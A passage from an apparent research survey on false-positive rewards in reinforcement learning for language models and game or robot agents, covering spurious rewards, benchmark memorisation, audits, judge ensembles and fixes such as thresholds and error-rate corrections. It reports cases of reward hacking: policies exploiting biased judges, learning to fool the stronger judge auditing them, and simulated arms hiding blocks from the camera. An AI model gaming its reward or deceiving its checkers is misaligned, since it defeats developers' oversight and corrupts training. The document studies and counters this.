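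That size comparison doesn't rule out clipping. The ordinary part points in random directions, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates. At a ratio of 17, the two totals would be equally large after about 300 updates. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation, but the results of such runs vary a lot. The 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper still presents clipping as the explanation, and adds that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability.

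### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

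They then trained the model on the random arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. The graded reward produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. But besides being new to the model, these problems differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations, so a habit that helps with ordinary mathematics questions may not help with them.

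Evidence from inside the model supports the memorisation explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on wrong rewards. As training went on, the model assigned higher probabilities to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probabilities to the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. The researchers traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the model's score on memorised problems by adjusting particular neurons.

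Memorisation doesn't explain all the results. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to lay out its solutions better.

The clipping and memorisation explanations are also compatible. Clipping could push the model towards its common behaviour, which includes the right answer when the problem is memorised.

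### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already answer most of the training problems correctly. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, they calculate that random rewards take away, on average,

n × (G − n) / G

of the advantage that the correct responses should receive. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the responses are correct and 3 if twelve are.

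The formula explains less than they claim. The loss is also 3 if only four responses are correct, so that value isn't specific to strong models. The loss also equals the whole advantage that a perfect verifier would give the correct responses, so random rewards leave them no advantage on average. This can help explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

Their experiments are more persuasive. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The larger QwQ-32B improved on hard competition problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the base Llama model and the stronger model both show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the Llama result doesn't rule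 out memorisation.

The latest evidence suggests that none of the three explanations is complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on more carefully chosen data. Both snapshots then trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

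| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier snapshot | Average gain, later snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later snapshot | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later snapshot gained more from identical data, so the number of correct responses in the training data cannot explain the difference. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out memorised answers but not practice on similar problems, since the later snapshot's data included material chosen for particular tasks.

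In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model cannot have learned to solve particular problems from meaningless questions, so training probably strengthened a general way of answering.

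Random rewards are still a poor substitute for correct ones. In ordinary training, where each snapshot produced its own responses, the later snapshot gained 26.8 points on average, but only because four of its eight runs did very well. Across twelve snapshots from that stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three snapshots gained more than 10 points. For the snapshot from the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3.

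Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question, but the gains seem to depend on an ability the model already has. An untrained DoorKey agent has no such ability, so random rewards are unlikely to help it.

### What makes a false reward a useful stepping stone?

A false reward is most likely to help when the behaviour it rewards lies on the way to the goal. Suppose the DoorKey agent walks up to the key in 1 of 5 episodes and picks it up on 1 in 10 of those visits, so it gets the key once in 50 episodes. If a false reward trains it to walk up to the key every time, it will pick up the key in 1 of 10 episodes, five times as often. A false reward for going to the far corner would make it pick up the key less often.

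The agent should also be able to collect the reward only once. Otherwise, it could stay beside the key and collect the reward repeatedly, as in the dead-end corner, instead of continuing.

The false reward must also be smaller than the reward for completing the task. This is especially important for language models, which usually receive one reward for a whole response. If a half-finished answer earns 0.5 and a complete one earns 1, the complete answer stands out in a group of half-finished ones, but if both earn 1, training no longer favors finishing.

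Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a benefit. In the 2023 *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, half-value rewards for partial matches still slowed learning on average, although they did little harm to half of the runs in the easiest room. The agent must also be likely enough to find the next step by exploring. If the DoorKey agent picked up the key on only 1 in 10,000 visits, a reward for walking up to the key would mostly teach the agent to stay beside it.

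## How can false positives be found during training?

A developer usually has a full log of a training run, including the prompts, the responses, the rewards and every change to the network. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of this log alone is guaranteed to find false positives. The developer also needs outside information about which responses are correct, for example from a person who checks a sample of them.

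### What the training log leaves open

The proofs compare two possible worlds with the same verifier, starting policy and training method. Every accepted response is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. If both runs also use the same random choices, they draw the same prompt, sample the same response, receive the same reward from the verifier and make the same update. Each step therefore starts from the same policy in both worlds, and the two training logs stay identical however long training lasts.

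A run with false positives and the matching run without them produce identical logs, so an alarm that depends only on the log will go off in both or in neither. If it goes off in 90% of runs with false positives, it also goes off in 90% of the matching runs without them. Logging more detail, such as gradients or the probability of each response, doesn't help, because those are identical too.

A developer who knows that some rewarded responses are wrong still can't tell from the logs which ones. Suppose a verifier accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a problem, but only one is correct. The logs are the same whichever one it is, so a method that labels the answers from the logs alone gives the same labels in both cases and is wrong in at least one. With random guessing, the chance of an error is still at least 50% in one of the two cases.

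The same swap shows that no method is guaranteed to reduce false positives without also reducing correct responses. Training that makes the answer 15 rarer and leaves 12 alone helps if 12 is correct, but if 15 is correct, it removes correct answers and keeps the wrong ones. Penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point have the same problem because they contain no information about correctness.

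Moya and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated task and a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. They evaluated each run twice, swapping the labels of the correct and the wrong accepted responses. Training succeeded if it reduced false positives without losing correct responses. With the strongest penalty, it succeeded less than a quarter of the time under the first labelling and never under the second. With no penalty, it never succeeded under the first and always succeeded under the second. No setting succeeded under both labellings at the same moment.

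### What prior knowledge adds

The proofs assume that the verifier stays fixed, that it accepts every correct response, and that nobody has outside information about correctness. Dropping the second assumption doesn't make detection easier, since a verifier with false negatives leaves more possible worlds to tell apart. The third assumption matters most in practice, because the theorems only rule out a method that works in every possible world, and a developer can often use outside information to exclude many of those worlds.

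Some false positives can be found by checking a condition that every correct solution must meet. For example, an empty answer can't solve a mathematics problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu (2026) in which 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, so a check for empty answers would have found most of them. Similarly, in DoorKey, an agent can't have unlocked the door if the key is still on the floor.

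A language model can also supply this kind of knowledge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores in a training log and looks for the start of reward hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted bias. This is consistent with the theorems because the agent has its own information about what a good answer looks like.

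Such detectors still miss many reward hacks. The survey also cites Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), who tested a language model on artificial examples of reward hacking in code. Comparing ten attempts at once, instead of judging each alone, raised the model's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63. It scored between 0 and 0.4 on hacks classed as semantic.

### Auditing a sample of rewarded attempts

In an audit, a person or a more accurate judge checks a random sample of rewarded attempts. Suppose the auditor checks 200 attempts and finds that 20 failed the task. The estimated share of wrong rewards is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4 points, so the true share is probably between 6% and 14%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would require checking about 3,500 attempts.

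This share is 1 minus the precision, which is different from the false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose the verifier accepted 400 of 1,000 attempts, so about 40 of them were false positives. If the 600 rejected attempts all failed, there were 640 failures, and the FPR is 40/640, or about 6%. Auditing some of the rejected attempts as well would test that assumption by checking for false negatives.

An audit can easily miss a rare error. If the auditor finds no errors in 200 rewarded attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A trigger that appears in 1 in 1,000 rewarded attempts has only an 18% chance of appearing in that sample. Training can still make it common later.

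The margin is also valid only if the errors are independent, but errors often cluster in a few tasks. Of the 2,821 apparent false rewards that Zhang checked, 47.6% had gone to programs that were really wrong. The formula for independent errors would give a margin of 1.8 points. Allowing for clustering by task, Zhang's interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%, or about 12 points either side. The 2,821 checks were therefore only about as informative as 66 independent ones. A fixed number of audits gives a better estimate when spread across many tasks, with a few attempts checked on each.

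The auditor can also be wrong. If it misses 20% of the false positives and wrongly flags 5% of the correct responses, a true share of 10% will look like 12.5%. A worse problem arises when the policy learns behaviour that fools the auditor as well as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger judge used to check them.

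### Why the sample must come from the current policy

An audit before training can show where a verifier is weak. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. Tasks with more flagged solutions tended to produce more false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the false positives in that experiment did not become more common as the policy trained, so the early sample stayed representative.

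Auditing the starting model's answers often underestimates the false-positive rate later in training. When Egashira and colleagues had a verifier accept near misses, its false-positive rate soon reached almost 100%, far above the rate such an audit would have given. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

Two audits may still be too few to catch a problem in time. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, no policy had begun to exploit its planted bias by step 60. Three of the six biases took over between steps 68 and 116, and the others at steps 301, 460 and 478. Biases took over sooner when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. The two slowest biases rewarded features that were much rarer in good answers.

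The initial error rate isn't enough to decide when to audit. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied language models that learn to exploit their reward when writing code. They found that the initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking became dominant, and that the timing varied a lot even between repeated runs. Their simulator learns from a few smaller training runs and predicts a range of times when hacking is likely to start in a new run. They used it to choose the order of training tasks, and found orders that let training run 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant.

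Audits therefore need to be frequent as well as recent. In the earlier example, the odd movement's share of the failures doubled every round, so an audit every ten rounds could miss the entire rise.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training update. Their method, projected audit correction, aims to make false positives rarer without slowing the growth in accepted responses. Each round has five steps:

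1. The policy writes responses and the verifier accepts or rejects them. The program uses the results to estimate g, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. An auditor checks each accepted response with a known probability. If that probability is one in four, each false positive found counts four times, to make up for those the auditor didn't check.
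3. The program uses these false positives to estimate h, the direction that raises the rate of false positives fastest.
4. It removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g.
5. It changes the weights in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Subtracting h itself would also make false positives rarer, but it can make correct responses rarer too, because correct and wrong responses depend on many of the same network weights. Since h⊥ is at right angles to g, subtracting it leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged for a very small step. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the accepted responses are all the correct ones plus the false positives, so any reduction in false positives from the correction is matched by an equal increase in correct responses.

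For example, suppose the network has two weights, with g = (4, 0) and h = (2, 1). Then h⊥ = (0, 1), and the direction that raises the rate of correct responses fastest is g − h = (2, −1). The table shows how fast each kind of response changes, with the strengths chosen so that both corrections reduce false positives equally.

| Update | False positives | Correct responses | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
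| g (no correction) | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| g − 2h (unprojected) | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| g − 10h⊥ (projected) | −2 | +18 | +16 |

The projected correction has to be stronger to achieve the same reduction. With a λ below 8, false positives would still become more common, though more slowly than without the correction. If h pointed exactly along g, h⊥ would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on w, the share of accepted responses that are wrong:

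w(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × w(0) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

D bounds how strongly the ordinary reward pushes the policy towards false positives, and κ measures how much useful direction remains after the projection. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the limit falls towards 5%. The proof requires audits that cover every false positive the policy produces, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training.

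### Results of the correction

In simulated bandit tasks, the projected correction made false positives rarer and correct responses more common. The unprojected correction at first made both rarer. Ordinary training and training with the penalty on the reward gradient both made false positives more common. When the auditor always checked the same set of responses, and that set included only a small part of the false positives, false positives remained common at the end of training.

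The researchers then trained Qwen2-0.5B on the digit-replacement task in which the verifier checks only the last two digits. A program supplied error-free audit labels. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 responses, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | — | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
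| GRPO + unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO + projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO + unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO + projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses was almost as effective as auditing all of them. With the projected correction, it took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

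The projection made no real difference to the final result, but it improved sample efficiency. With full auditing, accuracy after 80 responses was 85.0% with the projected correction and 65.6% with the unprojected one. After 160 responses, the figures were 98.1% and 90.0%.

The test favoured audits because the task was small, the labels contained no errors, and every accepted response had a chance of being checked. The experiments also don't compare the correction with a simpler use of the same audits, such as setting the reward to 0 for each false positive the auditor finds. They therefore show that a modest number of correct labels can prevent reward hacking in this task, but not that projection is the best way to use those labels.

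### Using a trusted judge every few steps

A developer can also replace the usual verifier with a trusted judge at regular intervals. Egashira and colleagues tried this in arithmetic experiments, using a program with the correct answers as the judge. When they used it once every 10 steps, errors that had caused a plateau mostly caused only a delay. An error that had caused a collapse still caused one, only slightly more slowly. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the trusted judge every second step.

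Each run had 500 steps of 256 responses, so using the trusted judge every 10 steps requires 12,800 judgements. Using it every second step requires 64,000, which covers half of all the responses. Checking that many sums is practical for a program but not for a human expert.

In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The cheap verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, and because it accepted every response, the models improved only on the steps that used the trusted judge. True performance can therefore improve even when the false-positive rate is high, so a developer needs to measure both.

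Choosing carefully where to use trusted labels may reduce the number needed. Gupta and Joshi cite *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), in which a model trained on rewards derived from its own answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Estimating the overall error rate still requires a random sample, because a targeted one contains too many suspicious cases.

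### Cheaper warning signs

For a game or robot agent, the easiest check is often to map where it collects rewards. Huang and colleagues' maps of *Montezuma's Revenge* clearly showed that agents were being rewarded for falling off cliffs. A map is useful because the developer knows where rewards should appear, but it doesn't reveal rewards given in the right place at the wrong time, such as for standing at the locked door without the key. For a language model, a rough equivalent is to look for phrases that have become much more common in rewarded answers. This would reveal a stock opening but not a subtle mistake in reasoning.

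Another warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while success on tasks held out of training stalls or falls. This sign can appear late. When Helff and colleagues (2026, cited by Gupta and Joshi) trained models on logic puzzles with a flawed programmed check, the reward and true performance began to separate only after about 250 steps. A gap also doesn't prove damage, since the leaky tests in Zhang's experiment inflated the reward but had almost no effect on new tasks.

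A rising held-out success rate doesn't rule out a problem either. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one model with a judge that gave a bonus for certain words. The model's score on medical questions rose from 42.8 to 44.4, but the same model reached 47.4 when trained without the bonus. The robot that learned to open the wrong drawer more often also improved its success rate.

Held-out results can mislead when a language model does the grading. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a model on instruction-following tasks with a judge biased towards self-praise. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without that bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, it scored higher (10.5 compared with 8.5). The researchers suggest that the grader may have rewarded the same habits as the biased judge.

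### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can also score each response with several reward models and treat disagreement as a warning. This catches mistakes that only some of the models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive what it misses. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared error c, which is the same for all the models, and an individual error u, which is independent of the others. With J models,

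variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. For example, if a panel of four models has Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of the average's error is 0.25. If a second panel of four has Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1, the disagreement is only 0.075, but the variance is 0.925. The models in the second panel disagree a tenth as much, but the error variance of their average score is almost four times as large.

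As with the training log, scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model scores a response 0.3 too high, the scores look the same as they would if the response were 0.3 better. Detecting the error requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the models.

Shared errors are common among real judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. J judges are as informative as J / (1 + (J − 1) × correlation) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In a pass-or-fail task, nine wrong judges would all agree, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the error.

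Training can teach a model to exploit these shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a model trained on the average score from four evaluators, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising. Adding evaluators does not solve this if they share a bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the panel grows, the trained policy approaches the one that best fits the biased average.

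Disagreement among judges may still help a developer choose which responses to audit, but the evidence is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most responses that verifiers disagreed about were wrong. However, Afrin and Shihab note that Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement to choose training examples for a language reward model and did no better than by choosing at random. An audit that checks only disputed responses would miss every error the judges share, so some of the sample should come from responses that all of them accepted.

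## What reduces the damage?

Developers can make the reward harder to earn, train the reward model on failures it wrongly accepts, or adjust the policy update for known error rates. Each approach works against only some false positives, and each either misses some real successes or requires more labelled data or computing time.

### Stricter rewards for game agents

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) to replace raw similarity scores. It works as follows:

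1. Before training, the reward model scores a calibration set of clips that really do carry out their instructions.
2. The developer picks a small number α and sets a threshold that a share 1 − α of these clips reach. With 100 clips and α = 0.1, the threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest score.
3. During training, the agent earns a reward only if its score reaches the threshold, and only once per instruction.
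4. The program also measures how often each instruction's signal fires. For every episode in the previous round of training, it finds the share of steps that reached the threshold, then averages these shares to get a frequency f.
5. The reward is max(s − f, 0), where s is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the last round had two episodes, and the signal for "climb the ladder" fired on 30 of 100 steps in one and 10 of 200 in the other. Then f, the average firing rate across the episodes, is (0.30 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175, and the agent earns 1 − 0.175 = 0.825 the next time the signal fires. If the signal had fired on 90% of steps in each episode, the agent would earn only 0.1.

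Giving the reward only once stops an agent from sitting in a dead-end corner and collecting reward up to a cap of 2.0. The discount is less precise because it depends on how often a signal fires, not on whether it is right. If falling off a cliff triggers the signal on 1% of steps, the agent still receives a reward of 0.99 for the fall.

The table gives the results for the three games. The first number in each cell is for the reward model that receives only the latest frame, and the second is for the one that receives recent play.

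| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity score | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| Threshold and single payment | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| Full BiMI + intrinsic | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |
| Intrinsic only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

BiMI helped most in Minigrid, where most of the gain came from the threshold and the one-time reward. In Crafter, these two changes helped slightly, but adding the discount lowered the score below that achieved with the raw similarity reward. Huang and colleagues attribute the mixed results in Crafter to features of the task.

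Combining BiMI with the intrinsic reward scored best in *Montezuma's Revenge*, 53% and 60% above the intrinsic reward alone. Adding raw similarity scores instead had barely helped. The researchers believe frequent false rewards had held back exploration, whereas BiMI's rarer rewards mark a few useful places and leave the intrinsic reward to guide the agent between them. Maps of the rewards fit this explanation, since agents using BiMI no longer earned much for falling off cliffs.

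In Minigrid, however, the combination scored at most 2.2 points more than the intrinsic reward alone, which is within the reported uncertainty. In Crafter, it scored well below both the intrinsic reward alone and plain PPO, which scored 16.8 with no extra reward. BiMI therefore removed most of the harm in Minigrid, but the instructions added a clear benefit in only one of the three games.

### What the threshold guarantees

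Huang and colleagues calibrate the threshold on a set that contains only successes. With α = 0.1, this limits the false-negative rate to about 10%, provided that the agent's successes resemble those in the set. They also describe the threshold as keeping false positives to a minimum, but the calibration does not guarantee this.

The false-positive rate is the share of failed clips that reach the threshold, which the calibration does not measure. It could be low, or it could be close to 90% if failures score almost as high as successes, as many of the altered clips did in the researchers' own tests. For a given score, this threshold admits the fewest failures of any that accepts 90% of successes, but the rate may still be very high.

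To limit false positives, a developer would have to calibrate the reward model's success threshold on failed attempts. These are easy to collect in a sparse-reward task because an untrained agent almost always fails. If none of 3,000 failed attempts reaches the threshold, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. This bound holds only for the policy that produced the attempts, so the developer would need to repeat the test as the agent learns.

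### Accepting only confident verdicts

A judge that answers yes or no can also be made stricter. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping nuts into a bowl. To save time on the real robot, they used a learned simulator that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. A vision-language model judged the simulated attempts, and the policy learned to imitate those the model accepted.

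This judge accepted too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no, even after training on labelled attempts. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 human-labelled attempts, 22 successes and 18 failures.

| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 15 | 10 |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
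| True-positive rate | 68% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 11% |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| Youden's J | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The stricter rule removed three-quarters of the false positives and a third of the true positives. With only 18 failures, the stricter rule's real false-positive rate could be between about 1% and 35%.

Rejecting some successful attempts does little harm in this system, because training leaves out rejected attempts and the simulator can easily generate more (Guo and colleagues used 500 per task in each round). After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of trials, compared with 46.0% at the start and 75.2% when the policy imitated only successful attempts from the real robot. They did not train a policy with the plain yes-or-no judge, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the threshold.

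More than half of the 40 attempts were successes. If only 1 attempt in 100 succeeded and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 1.5% under the plain rule and 4% under the stricter one.

### How strict should a threshold be?

A higher threshold can make learning faster or slower, depending on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for failures and 2 for successes. The table shows what happens in 100,000 attempts, 100 of which succeed. The last two columns show how many times slower learning is than with a perfect verifier, calculated from the equation for GRPO with random errors and very large groups.

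| Threshold | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Precision | Slowdown at 1 success in 1,000 | Slowdown at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 15,850 | 0.5% | 17 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,273 | 2% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 135 | 11% | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 42% | 10 | 7.0 |

When 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the best of these thresholds is 3, even though it misses 84% of the successes. A threshold of 4 is more precise but rewards only about two successes in 100,000 attempts. Once 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, a threshold of 2 is better. A developer might therefore start with a strict threshold and relax it as the agent improves, although none of the experiments here tests this.

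A threshold cannot separate failures from successes when both score equally high. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, for example, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures almost as high as successes, so a threshold that rejected most of those failures would probably reject most of the successes too.

### Giving the score a smaller role

Another approach is to keep the learned score out of the reward. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* uses the score to choose which saved steps the agent trains on most often, while the reward still comes only from the game. A false positive then wastes training time on a useless step, but it doesn't make that step look valuable.

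The choice of threshold still affects how quickly agents learn. On a 16-by-16 DoorKey grid, agents needed about 357,000 steps to reach 80% success with the default threshold of 0.5, which best separated good clips from bad ones in a labelled set. They needed about 537,000 steps when the program used the raw score without a threshold. With a looser threshold of 0.40, only two of the three runs reached 80%, and those two took about 755,000 steps. These agents learned with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and reuses old experience heavily.

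A similar restriction can work for language models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps led to reward hacking when it supplied the main reward. The hacking did not occur when the researchers used it only for groups in which every response had failed the usual check. These groups would otherwise give no signal, and the learned reward never conflicts with the reward for a correct answer because they contain none.

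### Learning from successes and unlabelled attempts

Stricter rules do not change the reward model. A reward model trained only on successes has little basis for rejecting failures, but labelling the agent's attempts takes time. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained the reward model on the attempts without labelling them.

In one form of imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and its output becomes the reward. The usual method treats every attempt as a failure. This is nearly right at first, but as the agent improves, some attempts succeed. The classifier can then tell these attempts from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting, and it begins to withhold rewards from real successes.

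Positive-unlabeled learning treats the attempts as a mixture instead. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. Let L₁ be the classifier's average loss on a set of examples if they are all labelled as successes, and L₀ the average loss if they are all labelled as failures. Then

L₀(attempts) = η × L₀(successes) + (1 − η) × L₀(failures).

The last term is what the classifier needs but cannot measure directly. Rearranging gives it in terms of the two sets that are available, so the full loss is

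η × L₁(successes) + [L₀(attempts) − η × L₀(successes)].

For example, if η is 0.2 and L₀ is 0.5 on the attempts and 2.0 on the known successes, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The average loss on the hidden failures is then 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A large network can memorise the known successes and push their L₀ up to, say, 3.0. The bracket would then be −0.1, which is impossible for a real loss. Xu and Denil stop the bracket from falling below a small limit, −β.

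To reduce false positives, they used the same loss to train a classifier to detect whether a state resembles the reward model's training states. Those training states are the classifier's positive examples, and states from the agent are its unlabelled examples. The agent receives no reward in a state classified as unfamiliar, whatever the reward model predicts.

Without this check, simulated robot arms learned to exploit the camera. One dropped the object it was supposed to lift but kept its reward because the gripper was out of view. Another hid all the blocks it was supposed to stack. With the check, the arm learned to lift the object about as well as with the true reward. In a walking task, using the lowest prediction from several reward models helped at first, but performance then fell because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

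The true rewards in these tasks also gave credit for partial progress, so they were not sparse. The method needs a value for η, which Xu and Denil kept fixed even though the share of successes changes as the agent learns. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, and higher values made the imitation classifier label failures as successes. At the start of training, 0.5 would be far too high for an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

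### Retraining on the policy's own failures

Labelled failures are more informative than unlabelled attempts, especially when they come from the policy being trained. The clearest figures come from the simulator that Guo and colleagues used. If it shows the robot grasping a block that would really have slipped, even a perfect judge will reward the attempt. They replayed 50 recorded interactions, 30 successful and 20 failed, in two versions of the simulator. The version trained further on expert demonstrations alone showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. The version also trained on the robot's own attempts showed only 1 failure as a success, though it reproduced slightly fewer of the successes correctly (26, compared with 28). Each round of data collection took 50 real attempts per type of task, and people had to reset the robot and record the outcomes.

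Developers of language models can collect the phrases that fool a judge and retrain it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report results from Li, Wu and Liu, who found that most of their judge's false positives were empty answers. Retraining cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 over ten runs. It also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

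A new search found other phrases that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy that trains for long enough could find some of these phrases too, so one round of retraining may only postpone the problem.

Programmed checks need repair instead of retraining. Repairs remove only the weaknesses that someone has found, but a few can prevent many false rewards. The survey cites Zhang's finding that fixing the 18 worst sets of MBPP tests removed about half of the false rewards. In another study in the survey, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60. Helff and colleagues closed a loophole in their logic puzzles with a stricter check, which kept the training reward and true performance almost equal.

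### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates but can't fix its errors, a formula can make the rewards correct on average. A successful response earns TPR on average and a failed one earns FPR. Subtracting FPR from every reward and dividing by J, which is TPR − FPR, gives

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J.

The average reward is now (TPR − FPR)/J = 1 for a success and (FPR − FPR)/J = 0 for a failure. With an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90%, J is 0.8, so the reward is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for an accepted response and −0.1/0.8 = −0.125 for a rejected one. Of ten failures, on average one is accepted and nine are rejected, so their rewards sum to 1.125 − 9 × 0.125 = 0.

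The correction leaves individual rewards wrong and magnifies their errors. The variance of a failure's corrected reward is FPR × (1 − FPR) / J². The table assumes equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Each error rate | J | Accepted earns | Rejected earns | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |

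The correction restores the size of the average update but adds no information about which responses are right. At error rates of 45%, a developer would have to average rewards over about 176 times as many responses as at 10% to estimate the true reward equally well.

This formula alone has no effect in GRPO, because normalising the rewards within each group cancels any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation. They subtract the part of the corrected rewards' variance that comes from verifier errors, and divide by the square root of what remains.

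In the earlier example, 10% of responses are good, the FPR is 10% and there are no false negatives. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.19, of which errors account for 0.10. The remaining 0.09 equals the variance with a perfect verifier. The gap in average advantage between good and bad responses returns from 2.3 to 3.3, its error-free value.

The correction works less well in small groups. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, the same error rates give an estimated true variance of about 0.046, and the false positive's advantage rises from 2.6 to about 4.5. The correction is right on average over many groups, but in this one it reinforces the wrong answer more strongly.

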